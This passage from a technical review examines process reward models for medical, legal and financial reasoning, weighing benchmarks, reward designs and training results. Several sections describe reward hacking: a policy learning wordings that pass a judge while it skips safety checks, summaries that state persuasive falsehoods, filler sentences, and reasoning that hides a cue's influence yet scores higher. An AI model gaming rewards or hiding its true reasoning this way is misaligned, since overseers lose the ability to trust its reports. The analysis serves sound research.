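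This kind of judge checks whether a step agrees with the passages it was given, which is close to checking whether the step is valid if the search found the right passages. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier medical judges, including Med-PRM, for relying on one fixed set of documents throughout, and trains a judge to use tools. A guideline can't show whether this patient has had a clot before, so the judge also needs the patient's record.

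Yun and colleagues used their PRM to choose among finished responses. On American medical exam questions, majority voting over 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.9 percent of the time, and weighting the votes by PRM score raised this to 78.2 percent. They also fine-tuned the model on the chains of thought that the PRM rated highest, but the average accuracy of its responses fell slightly, from 68.8 to 67.2 percent. This suggests that a PRM that is good at picking answers may not improve a model when used to choose its training data.

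### Measuring the gain in probability

Miao and colleagues avoid both the judge and the sampling. Their model, which diagnoses patients with the help of a search engine, earns rewards for finding useful documents and for summarising them well. A second model, which stays frozen during training, measures usefulness. If L is the average log-probability per token that the frozen model gives to the correct diagnosis, the gain from new information is

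$$\Delta = L(\text{diagnosis} \mid \text{case, new information}) - L(\text{diagnosis} \mid \text{case})$$

If the geometric mean of the token probabilities rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Because the gain is continuous, a document about a closely related disease can receive some reward. Calculating the gain adds only about 3.4 percent overhead to each training step.

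The gain measures how strongly a summary moves the frozen model towards an answer the developer already knows. Because the policy writes the summaries, it can increase the gain with a persuasive falsehood. Writing "these findings confirm a pulmonary embolism" would probably raise the probability of that answer more than listing the swollen calf and the low oxygen, whether or not the findings confirm it.

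The rule for documents has a different weakness. It rewards the policy when a search brings a larger gain than the previous one, and ignores decreases. Miao and colleagues saw that a policy might waste its first search to make the second look better, so they give no reward if the first gain is zero or negative. But a policy can still get the reward after a nearly useless first search. Gains of 0.1 and then 0.9 are rewarded as an improvement of 0.8, while the reverse order gets no reward, even though the policy found the same evidence sooner. A policy that needs only one search also gets no reward from this rule.

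Even so, the method improved diagnosis. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score across four datasets was 27.1, compared with 23.3 for a system that rewarded only the final answer. Most of the gain came from the dataset used in training and two of the three others. On the remaining dataset, a set of exam questions, the scores were almost the same (15.7 and 15.9). These scores measure the diagnosis, not whether the summaries were accurate.

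The next table applies the five methods to two of the faulty steps from the embolism case.

| Method | "The clear X-ray proves there is a clot" | "She had a clot some years ago" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the record | Accepts it, since the X-ray was clear | Rejects it |
| Doctor's label | Rejects it | Rejects it, if the doctor checks the record |
| Successful continuations | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it |
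| Judge with guidelines | Rejects it, if the passages cover the point | Rejects it only if the judge also checks the record |
| Gain in probability | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it |

None of the five would penalise the third fault, the unmentioned opinion of the referring doctor.

### What exists in law and finance

Most published work on scoring steps outside mathematics is in medicine. In law, developers have tended to score one important step or the response as a whole. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the factors that affect sentencing, such as the amount of money involved, whether the offence took place in public and the defendant's attitude towards confessing. A rule, a person or a language model can do the scoring, and each would measure something different.

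Kang and colleagues reward consistency between neighbouring sections of a judgment: from facts to statutes, from statutes to charge, and from charge to sentence. They describe their three scores as lightweight proxies. A model that cites the wrong statute and then names the charge that matches it could still score well on the statute-to-charge link. *LexReward* (2026) turns each dimension of a taxonomy of good legal responses into a rubric. It uses the rubrics to build examples of better and worse responses for training a reward model, which therefore scores whole responses rather than individual steps.

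Finance has a true step-level example in *Fin-PRM* (2025), which scores both individual steps and the complete solution. The paper compares it in GRPO training with a rule-based reward and a PRM trained on mathematics. Accuracy improved with Fin-PRM and the rule-based reward, but fell sharply late in training with the mathematics PRM. A developer in law or finance who borrows a judge from another field should expect to test it first.

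### A medical test for judges

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for medicine. Its questions come from seven existing datasets, and each question has a correct chain of thought written by an expert or a language model. Other language models then inserted 14 types of error into these chains. Some errors introduce something wrong, such as an invented test result, an altered dose or adult treatment for a child, while others remove something needed, such as an allergy check or a diagnosis the doctor should have considered.

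The test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 step labels. Each question has one correct and one corrupted chain of thought. Eighty-six doctors from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. In almost every case, one doctor annotated it and another checked the result.

To measure how far doctors agree, the researchers had two of them independently label the same 1,000 corrupted chains. They agreed on 84.7 percent of the steps. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

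$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the steps. The doctors covered roughly 69 percent of the distance from there to perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it leaves about one step in seven on which two doctors disagreed. All 1,000 chains were based on expert reasoning, so agreement on the chains that language models wrote could be different.

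Using language models to check doctors' corrections may make the test easier for models. When a doctor corrected a label, the researchers kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They removed the questions that failed this vote, 1,600 out of nearly 15,000. Some of those corrections were presumably mistakes, but others may have been cases where doctors know something that models don't.

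### Reading the score

The main metric, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding flawed steps and one for recognising correct steps. The researchers prompted 20 general and medical models to act as judges, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 percent. A PRM that they trained from Qwen3-8B on 6,870 separate questions scored 86.6 percent, with 82.5 for flawed steps and 90.8 for correct ones. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6 models, so a current model might do better.

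An average of this kind doesn't show how well a judge separates correct steps from flawed ones, which is what a developer most needs to know. The table shows how often several judges rejected flawed steps and accepted correct ones in corrupted chains. The last column is the share of correct steps accepted minus the share of flawed steps accepted. If the policy receives a reward of 1 for each accepted step, this difference is the average extra reward, in hundredths, for writing a correct step instead of a flawed one.

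| Judge | PRMScore | Flawed steps rejected | Correct steps accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM (Qwen3-8B) | 86.6% | 75.7% | 95.2% | 70.9 |
| Trained PRM (Qwen3-4B) | 86.4% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4% | 79.0% | 74.3% | 53.3 |
| PRM trained on mathematics (Qwen2.5) | 62.7% | 31.7% | 94.5% | 26.2 |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% | 39.9% | 23.7 |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 46.8% | 9.7% | 96.4% | 6.1 |
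| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0% | 85.7% | 15.9% | 1.6 |

QwQ-32B rejects more flawed steps than any other judge in the table, but only because it rejects nearly everything, so training against it would teach a policy almost nothing about correctness. GPT-5.4 rejects slightly more flawed steps than the best trained PRM, so the PRM's advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The two trained PRMs have almost identical scores, but the smaller one raises a false alarm in 6 percent of error-free chains and the larger one in 2 percent.

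The Med-PRM labels that agreed closely with doctors came from the large judge, which knew the correct answer. The table shows how the small PRM trained on such labels performs on new questions, where it rejects 60 percent of correct steps.

The two kinds of error also affect training differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that rejecting correct steps mainly slows a policy's exploration, while accepting flawed ones steers it towards flawed reasoning. It attributes the second error to training data with far more correct steps than flawed ones, which leads a PRM to over-credit plausible mistakes. This would favour a strict judge, though strictness also does harm if the steps it wrongly rejects are the careful ones.

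### Errors the trained judge misses

The trained PRM detected some types of error much more reliably than others. It rejected 97.5 percent of steps with a numerical error and 95.5 percent of those that followed a distracting detail. But it rejected only 53.4 percent of steps that skipped a prerequisite, such as recommending a scan with contrast dye without checking the patient's kidneys, and 68.8 percent of those that left out a safety check.

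Omissions are probably hard for this kind of judge to detect because it scores only the steps that are present. It has to detect the gap while scoring a later step, which may be sensible in itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM also missed about a third of steps that stated a false medical fact.

The researchers compared training sets of equal size with and without each type of error. Including missing safety checks raised the detection rate for that error by 20 percentage points, and including skipped prerequisites raised the rate for those by 7. In both cases, the share of error-free chains with a false alarm rose by between 1 and 2 points. Without the doctors' review, the PRM's overall detection rate fell from 76.7 to 70.1 percent on average, and false alarms on error-free chains rose from 2.1 to 5.6 percent.

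Another experiment casts doubt on whether the PRM finds errors by comparing the steps with the case. Zheng, Wang and colleagues replaced each question with a different one from the same dataset and left the chain of thought alone. A judge that made this comparison should have changed many of its verdicts, since the steps now described another patient's findings. The PRM gave the same verdict on 96.7 percent of steps. On the original questions it had rejected 86.4 percent of steps with invented information, so it may partly be recognising how the benchmark's models write inventions. A simple classifier given only the words of a single step also did better than chance, scoring 67.6 percent on a matched subset.

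This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants grounded reasoning. The question swap is easy to run on any judge, and a judge whose scores hardly change after the swap is not checking the patient's record.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a policy makes on its own, as the researchers acknowledge. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) describes a PRM that distinguished reference clinical notes from notes containing errors 98.8 percent of the time, but picked the note that doctors preferred only 56.2 percent of the time. The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, because doctors' preferences depend on more than errors, but a developer who saw only the first figure would still expect too much of the PRM.

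*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to test a judge. Its datasets, one of them medical, contain long solutions in which experts have identified the specific errors. The paper points out that most studies check whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, but few check whether it does so for the right reason. For example, a judge that rejects the X-ray step only because it contains the word "proves" would fail on the next patient's case.

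### From mathematics to medicine

A PRM trained on mathematics, the field with the most step labels, may miss most flawed steps in medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tried six such PRMs. They reported medical results only for the three that had first roughly matched their published scores on ProcessBench, the mathematics test described earlier, so that a faulty set-up could not explain a poor result. The best of the three rejected 31.7 percent of flawed medical steps, and the other two rejected about 5 percent. The best one belongs to the same family as the PRM that hurt training in *Fin-PRM*, and appears to be the same model.

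Transfer in the other direction worked better. The medical PRM based on Qwen3-8B scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without training on mathematics labels, compared with 10.8 for the same model before its medical training. The researchers call the transfer asymmetric, but the starting model seems to matter as much as the direction. A PRM based on Llama had the highest medical score, 87.2 percent, but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. On a second mathematics test, the Qwen3-8B version rejected just 24.7 percent of flawed steps. A judge therefore has to be tested in the field where it will be used.

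### What a policy gains by skipping a check

In the embolism case, doctors usually confirm the diagnosis with a CT scan that uses contrast dye. The dye can harm weak kidneys, so the chain of thought should include a check of kidney function before the recommendation to scan. Suppose the check and the recommendation count as one step, which earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise.

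Suppose the judge accepts a correct check 95 percent of the time, which is about the trained PRM's rate for correct steps in the table. The expected reward for including a correct check is then 0.95. If the policy skips the check and the judge misses the omission half the time, the expected reward is 0.50. Skipping the check therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.45. If the judge caught every omission, skipping would lower it by 0.95.

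So the judge still discourages skipping, but only about half as strongly as it should. In general, let a be the chance that the judge accepts the correct version, m the chance that it misses the omission and c whatever else the policy loses by including the check, such as a penalty for length. Skipping pays if

$$c > a - m$$

which here means c > 0.45.

Frequent mistakes can make omitting a step more rewarding than including it. The check may require a calculation of creatinine clearance, and the trained PRM catches 97.5 percent of numerical errors. If the policy gets the calculation wrong with probability e, including it earns 0.95(1 − e) + 0.025e. Once e exceeds about 0.49, this is less than the 0.50 earned by leaving the calculation out, because the judge is much better at detecting a wrong number than a missing one. A doctor might prefer the wrong number because it is visible.

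In a GRPO group of eight rollouts, four might include the check and four might skip it. If the judge accepts all four that include it and two that skip it, the six accepted rollouts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two rejected ones each get −1.73. On average the update discourages skipping, but it reinforces the two accepted rollouts that skipped the check exactly as much as the four that included it.

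These figures treat the judge's misses as random, but a fixed PRM gives the same text the same score every time. A judge that misses omissions "half the time" therefore always misses some and always catches others, and the policy can learn which wordings get through. Once it finds a wording that always passes, skipping the check earns 1.00 and including it earns 0.95. This small difference in reward can still lead to a large difference in advantage. If seven rollouts in a group use that wording and the eighth includes the check but sets off a false alarm, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38.

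*VeriGate* reports a possible sign of this kind of learning. Training a policy directly on combined PRM scores raised those scores, while results from a separate answer checker stayed flat. To catch the same pattern in the reasoning, a developer can regularly ask doctors to read a sample of steps that the judge has accepted. Those steps should come from the policy's latest rollouts, because the judge's tests before training did not include the wordings the policy learns during training.

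A separate rule could check the whole chain of thought for the most important prerequisites, such as a kidney result before any recommendation of contrast dye. The rule should also compare that result with the patient's record. Otherwise the policy can satisfy the rule by writing that the kidneys are normal, whatever the record shows.

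## Combining process and outcome rewards, and what the combination gains

A developer with a usable judge of reasoning still has to decide how much weight to give its scores relative to the correctness of the final answer. Combining the two rewards could produce more correct answers, better reasoning, or both. Studies since 2022 have found that one can improve without the other.

### An early comparison on school mathematics

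*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. The most outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt, then trained on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. The most process-based model imitated human-written solutions. Each model attempted every test problem 96 times, and its most common answer was graded.

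The outcome-based model gave wrong answers 23.5 percent of the time, and the process-based model 22.3 percent. They differed more in how often they reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of the outcome-based model's and 11.4 percent of the process-based model's. For example, one solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

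The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. Counting only flaws that both annotators saw gives 7.9 and 4.8 percent, and counting those that either saw gives 31.7 and 18.0 percent.

This comparison also sets imitation against a simple form of reinforcement learning, so it does not test a process reward. Uesato and colleagues came closer to such a test in other experiments, where they used a reward model to choose among the 96 solutions and sometimes to train the policy as well.

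| Starting point | Training signal | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | PRM trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Once the model had imitated human solutions, choosing an outcome reward or a process reward made no visible difference to how often its reasoning was flawed. The choice mattered more for the model that started from five examples, though even a reward model trained only on final answers helped that model. The reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, and with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than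 working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. A wrong step can often still lead to the right answer on multiple-choice medical questions.

### How FaithMed scores a step

FaithMed, by Zhang and colleagues, applies a process reward to medical questions. Its policy is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters that can search medical literature. Each step consists of reasoning followed by a search or the final answer.

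The rubric follows the five stages of evidence-based medicine. *Ask* covers whether the model states a specific clinical question, and *Acquire* covers whether it searches for evidence that would answer it. *Appraise* covers whether the model reports the evidence accurately and notices gaps and conflicts. *Apply* covers whether it checks that the evidence fits this patient, and *Assess* covers whether it expresses uncertainty, reconsiders its first idea and weighs trade-offs.

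The researchers started with 26 criteria and had a judge apply them to 300 responses from a larger model. They merged criteria whose scores had a correlation above 0.70, rewrote those that applied to fewer than a fifth of cases, and removed those that more than 95 percent or fewer than 5 percent of responses met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, three for each stage, and a medical expert then edited them.

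A criterion that every response meets can't separate good rollouts from bad ones, so removing it makes sense for training. But the statistics came from the larger model. A small policy might fail a safety check that the larger model almost always passes, and the refined rubric would no longer include that check.

Only some criteria apply to each step. In the embolism case, three steps might divide up as follows.

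| Step | Stages judged |
|---|---|
| Picks out the surgery and the swollen calf, then searches for signs that separate embolism from pneumonia | Ask, Acquire |
| Reads the results, then searches for the risks of contrast dye | Acquire, Appraise, Apply |
| Reads the new results and answers "pulmonary embolism" | Appraise, Apply, Assess |

Zhang and colleagues compare each step only with similar steps, so that a first search is not judged against a final answer. All the first steps for a question form one group. Later steps are grouped together if they followed similar search results, using a text-similarity threshold of 0.8. Within each group, they subtract the average score on each criterion, combine the differences into a single step score, and normalise it as GRPO does. A step that follows unusual search results may be alone in its group, in which case its process advantage is zero.

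The advantage for step k of rollout i is then

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.05 \times A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

### When the small term decides the update

A process term with a weight of 0.05 barely changes the update in a group with both right and wrong answers. The table shows the combined advantage for a better step (process advantage +1) and a worse one (−1) in groups of eight rollouts.

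| Group | Right answer, better step | Right answer, worse step | Wrong answer, better step | Wrong answer, worse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | +1.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| All right | +0.05 | −0.05 | – | – |
| All wrong | – | – | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the mixed group, training still reinforces a step that invents a clot in the patient's history if the answer is right, but with an advantage of 0.95 instead of 1.05. The process term can't reverse the direction of the update even in a lopsided group. With seven right answers and one wrong one, each right answer has an outcome advantage of +0.38, and the process term among eight comparable steps can add or subtract at most 0.13.

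When all the answers to a question get the same outcome reward, the process term provides the only reward signal. This happens often on questions the model usually gets right. If it answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, all eight rollouts will be correct 43 percent of the time. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes tracking the share of questions on which rewards vary, which a developer could use to see how many questions still provide a training signal through the outcome reward. The FaithMed experiments don't separate groups with identical outcome rewards from groups with mixed ones, so nobody knows how much of the method's benefit comes from the identical groups.

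Whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are combined matters as much as their weights. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines the average step score and the correctness of the answer into one reward for the whole response. If all the answers are right, the shared outcome reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, as *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the remaining differences in step scores, as it does with a lightly weighted format reward. Suppose four correct rollouts have average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and these count for 5 percent of the reward. Their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, as large as if the answers had differed in correctness. Normalising the two rewards separately,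 as FaithMed does, and then applying the 5 percent weight would make these advantages a twentieth as large.

### What FaithMed gained in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on seven medical benchmarks. The table gives the models' average accuracy with and without an initial stage of training to imitate correct responses from DeepSeek-R1.

| Rewards | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
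|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Outcome and whole-episode process | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome and step-level process | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without the imitation stage, adding step-level rewards improved on outcome-only training by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. The paper's abstract reports the average, 5.8 points. Its introduction gives 10.8 points, which the results do not support.

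After the models are trained to imitate good examples, the gains over outcome-only training shrink to 1.1 and 2.1 points. This may be because the process reward partly taught these small models how to search and use what they found, which the examples also teach. The results don't include a range across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

For the 4B model, more than half of the 4.7-point gain comes from one benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0 to 56.5 percent. Ye and colleagues found many errors in that benchmark's answer key. Accuracy on the other six benchmarks rose by an average of 2.5 points, but on one of them, the health questions of MMLU-Pro, it fell from 66.1 to 63.5 percent. The 1.7B model's gains are spread more evenly.

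Whole-episode process rewards, which give every step the same rubric feedback, hardly helped. After imitation learning, they did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to credit going to the wrong steps. A sensible first search can lose credit because the model later misreads a document, and few of the criteria in the episode's score concern the search. Grouping similar steps did little to fix this when the reward covered the whole episode.

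### Who graded the reasoning

The rubric scores rose much more than accuracy. For the 4B model, Acquire rose from 30.2 to 53.9, Appraise from 26.1 to 48.5 and Apply from 23.3 to 41.4. Assess stayed low, at 19.1.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the judge during training and appears to have graded the results too, since its scores in a separate comparison of judges match the 4B results on all five stages after rounding. A policy may learn to satisfy one particular judge, so the results need checking with another. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash, which gave almost the same average score (51 against 50 percent). The two judges agreed on 80 percent of individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.52. The final scores are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. But both judges are from Google and applied the same rubric. The check also gives no scores for the untrained model, so it supports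 the final scores better than the size of the improvement.

The comparison of rubric scores also lacks a model trained on outcomes alone, but another experiment partly makes up for this. Removing the reward for one stage from the 1.7B model's training lowered that stage's score by 8 to 9 points, or by 3 for Ask, so the process reward did change the behaviour it targeted. But for Acquire, Appraise and Apply, more than half of the improvement over the untrained model remained without that stage's reward. This remaining improvement must have come from the rewards for the other stages or for the answer.

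These scores measure compliance with the rubric, which overlaps with groundedness. One criterion requires every claim that cites a passage to match what the passage says. Another requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis and then reject it in its text, which it can do whether or not it ever leaned towards that diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a policy may satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

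### Too much weight, and too much compute

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) used the same additive formula with a fixed weight of 0.5 to train a model that edits film trailers. On three of four types of task, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone. Its process reward kept rising while its outcome scores fell, because it had learned to reason at length and repeat tool calls that the judge rated well.

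Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates worked better. The average score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone, and most of the gain came from the longest tasks. Video editing is very different from medicine, but developers in any domain can easily watch for the same warning sign. A developer who wants grounded reasoning for its own sake should also check that the reasoning stays grounded after the process reward is removed.

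The weights in different papers aren't directly comparable, because each method normalises its scores differently. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several weights within one method on mathematics. They scored steps by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only training with weights of 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

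They also found that continuations made up 91 percent of all the text the model generated, so the amount of text needed for 584 outcome-only updates was enough for only 50 with step scores. In their main set-up, step scores led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points for the same amount of generated text and by 7.8 for the same training time. This is a drawback of sampling continuations more than of process rewards in general, since a judge that reads each step once needs far less computation.

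### Two methods named FaithRL

Two unrelated groups published methods called FaithRL in February 2026. Both reward groundedness, and neither gives the process reward a fixed weight.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions that require facts from several documents, or to decline when a necessary document is missing. The reward is y₀ for a right answer or a justified refusal, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and −x₀ for a wrong answer, where x₀ is the model's share of right answers before training and y₀ is its share of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2 percent right and 16.3 percent wrong on one test set, which would make the penalty for a wrong answer 3.6 times the reward for a right one. On an answerable question, attempting an answer would then have a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model had more than a 78 percent chance of being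 right.

The process part scales the outcome advantage. A verifier, Llama-3.3-70B, checks whether the evidence needed for the question supports each sentence. A positive rollout advantage is applied only to the supported sentences, and a negative one only to the unsupported sentences. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses positive weights that average one, so every step in a successful rollout still gets some credit.

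During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful change. The same verifier gave the rewards and, as far as the paper describes, measured the improvement. Averaged over three test sets, the Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 14.4 percent with GRPO to 7.3 percent with the full method, while right answers barely changed (82.8 and 82.4 percent). Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new reward for answering and refusing. Used alone, this reward cut wrong answers to 8.8 percent but also lowered right answers to 79.8 percent. Adding step scaling recovered most of that loss, but step scaling without the new outcome reward lowered right answers to 77.8 percent. The full method took 13.7 percent more GPU time than GRPO.

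Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, train small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text. If the answer is wrong, every sentence in the chain of thought gets a reward of −1. If the answer is right, a small checking model gives each sentence +1 if the text supports it and −1 otherwise. The reasoning models learned to exploit this by writing supported sentences that added nothing, so the researchers added a penalty for sentences that keep returning to an earlier point.

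They also cut a chain of thought just before its first unsupported sentence and have the model regenerate the rest. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows why this helps. When two rollouts share an opening, the shared text receives the average of their advantages, and the difference between those advantages applies only to the text after they diverge. Even an outcome reward therefore gives some credit to individual steps.

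On news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 5.4 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The grader was Qwen3-32B, which was not used to compute the training rewards. When the smaller model was trained using GRPO with only an outcome reward, its answers became better supported but its reasoning became less well supported.

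The accuracy gains are harder to trust. The smaller model averaged 62.3, against 38.7 with GRPO, but the GRPO run had gone badly, since the model scored 44.9 before any training. For the larger model, the gap was 3.8 points. Much of the improvement also seems to come from the second attempts. Without them, the smaller model's answers were hardly better supported than before training (67.2 percent, compared with 66.2).

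Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported steps matter when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions around the mistaken steps, and the two models gave answers unfaithful to the text on 59 and 49 percent of them. Keeping only the hardest of five questions each time inflated these figures, but the result suggests that at least some mistakes in the written steps reflected real misreadings that could cause errors elsewhere.

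The three methods treat the same step differently.

| Method | Unsupported step, right answer | Supported step, wrong answer | Signal when all answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithMed | Reinforced, slightly less than a good step | Discouraged, slightly less than a bad step | Small |
| Gui and colleagues | No effect | No effect | None |
| Nie and colleagues | Discouraged | Discouraged | Yes, if the steps differ |

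Gui and colleagues call a step "faithful" if it rests on the evidence the question requires, while Nie and colleagues use the word for a step that agrees with the text provided. Both definitions suit questions whose answers lie entirely in the documents. In the embolism case, the patient's record doesn't state that a clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely, so either checker might reject that valid step unless it also had a medical guideline. FaithMed's searches can supply such a source.

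### Accuracy, validity and groundedness together

Groundedness improved most consistently. It rose in both FaithRL studies, and FaithMed's rubric scores for the use of evidence rose too. Nie and colleagues provide the strongest support for this gain because they used a separate model for grading. But language models produced the scores in all three studies, and none of the main results relies on doctors or other experts reading the reasoning.

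Accuracy depends more on the model's starting point. FaithMed helped most when the model had not yet learned from good examples. The method of Gui and colleagues raised accuracy by 3.6 points over GRPO for a Llama model but lowered it by 0.4 for Qwen. A developer who cares only about accuracy should therefore train both models to imitate the same examples, then compare a process reward with outcome-only training on the same budget.

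Uesato and colleagues' study of school mathematics is still the main evidence on validity that uses human readers. Newer checkers partly test validity, since a claim that distorts its source fails on both groundedness and truth, but they can still miss a bad inference from an accurate citation.

None of these studies tested faithfulness by adding a hint and checking whether the model disclosed it, or by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed accordingly. Groundedness improved, but faithfulness may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

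## How process rewards can produce plausible but unfaithful reasoning

A judge that scores reasoning steps sees only what the model wrote, and the text doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. The judge can therefore reward sound, well-supported reasoning that the model didn't use, and may score it higher than an honest account of how the model reached the answer.

### The same text earns the same reward

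Suppose two models read the embolism case, with the referring doctor's opinion at the end of the prompt. Model A infers the diagnosis from the surgery, the swollen calf and the low oxygen. Model B settles on embolism because the doctor suggested it, then lists the same findings as its reasons. If the two responses match word for word, the judge receives the same prompt x, chain of thought c and answer a both times, so

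$$R_A = R(x, c, a) = R_B$$

A better rubric, a stronger judge or a panel of doctors would not distinguish the two models, because both produce the same text. Training depends only on the score, so it does not favour model A. In model B, the update makes that text more likely and probably strengthens the habit of deferring to the doctor that produced it.

Pan and colleagues use the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. They contrast it with flaws such as a preference for long responses, which developers can in principle correct by designing a better reward. Faithfulness bias is harder to correct because the reward model never observes the computation it is supposed to supervise.

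The equation shows only that the two models receive the same reward. A process reward could make reasoning less faithful only if faithful and unfaithful responses differed in their text and the judge scored the unfaithful ones higher.

The equation also covers only one response. When the referring doctor is wrong, model B answers wrongly and loses the outcome reward, so training on enough of these cases would make it defer less. If the doctors are usually right, deferring raises accuracy and training encourages it. The outcome reward mainly affects whether the model relies on the doctor's opinion, not whether it discloses this in its chain of thought.

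### When the model needs its written steps

Model B can choose its answer first and justify it afterwards because an embolism is easy to recognise. A model can't do this with a problem it can solve only by writing out the steps. Finding a drug dose that depends on a long kidney-function calculation may be such a problem, and if so, the calculation has to appear in the chain of thought in some form.

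Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in the reasoning text, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Mythos Preview can handle much longer maths problems with a chain of thought than without one. Replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance on maths, which suggests that it wasn't storing hidden information in the exact wording. The model did benefit a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so it can do some computation without any relevant text.

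This argument is less reassuring for medical exam questions, where Xu and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. Even a model that needs its written steps can leave something out of them, as the models in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment did with the patient's sex.

The identical-text argument also doesn't apply to rewards that depend on more than the text. For example, if a developer inserts the same error into both chains of thought, model A may change its answer while model B keeps the doctor's diagnosis. A reward based on that difference could favour model A.

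### Judges that prefer the unfaithful response

Faithful and unfaithful responses usually differ in their text, because a faithful one mentions what influenced the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested which kind a reward model would rate higher. They used exam questions on which a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, had changed a model's answer. For each question they sampled two responses with the same answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, rated each response separately from 0 to 10 and was told to rate responses higher if they followed the user's instructions.

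When ties are excluded, the response that hid the influence won 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the pair. An outcome reward would have given both responses the same score. Choosing the shorter response would have picked the one that hid the influence 69 to 82 percent of the time, so a length penalty may have a similar effect.

In one question, the model had to name the culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, that lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, it correctly answered "Mississippian". When the professor favoured "Hohokam", the model admitted in one response that Mississippian seemed the best fit but said it should respect the professor's choice. GPT-4o scored this response 0. In the other response, the model fitted the evidence to the answer it was going to give by claiming that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders,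 and GPT-4o scored it 9.

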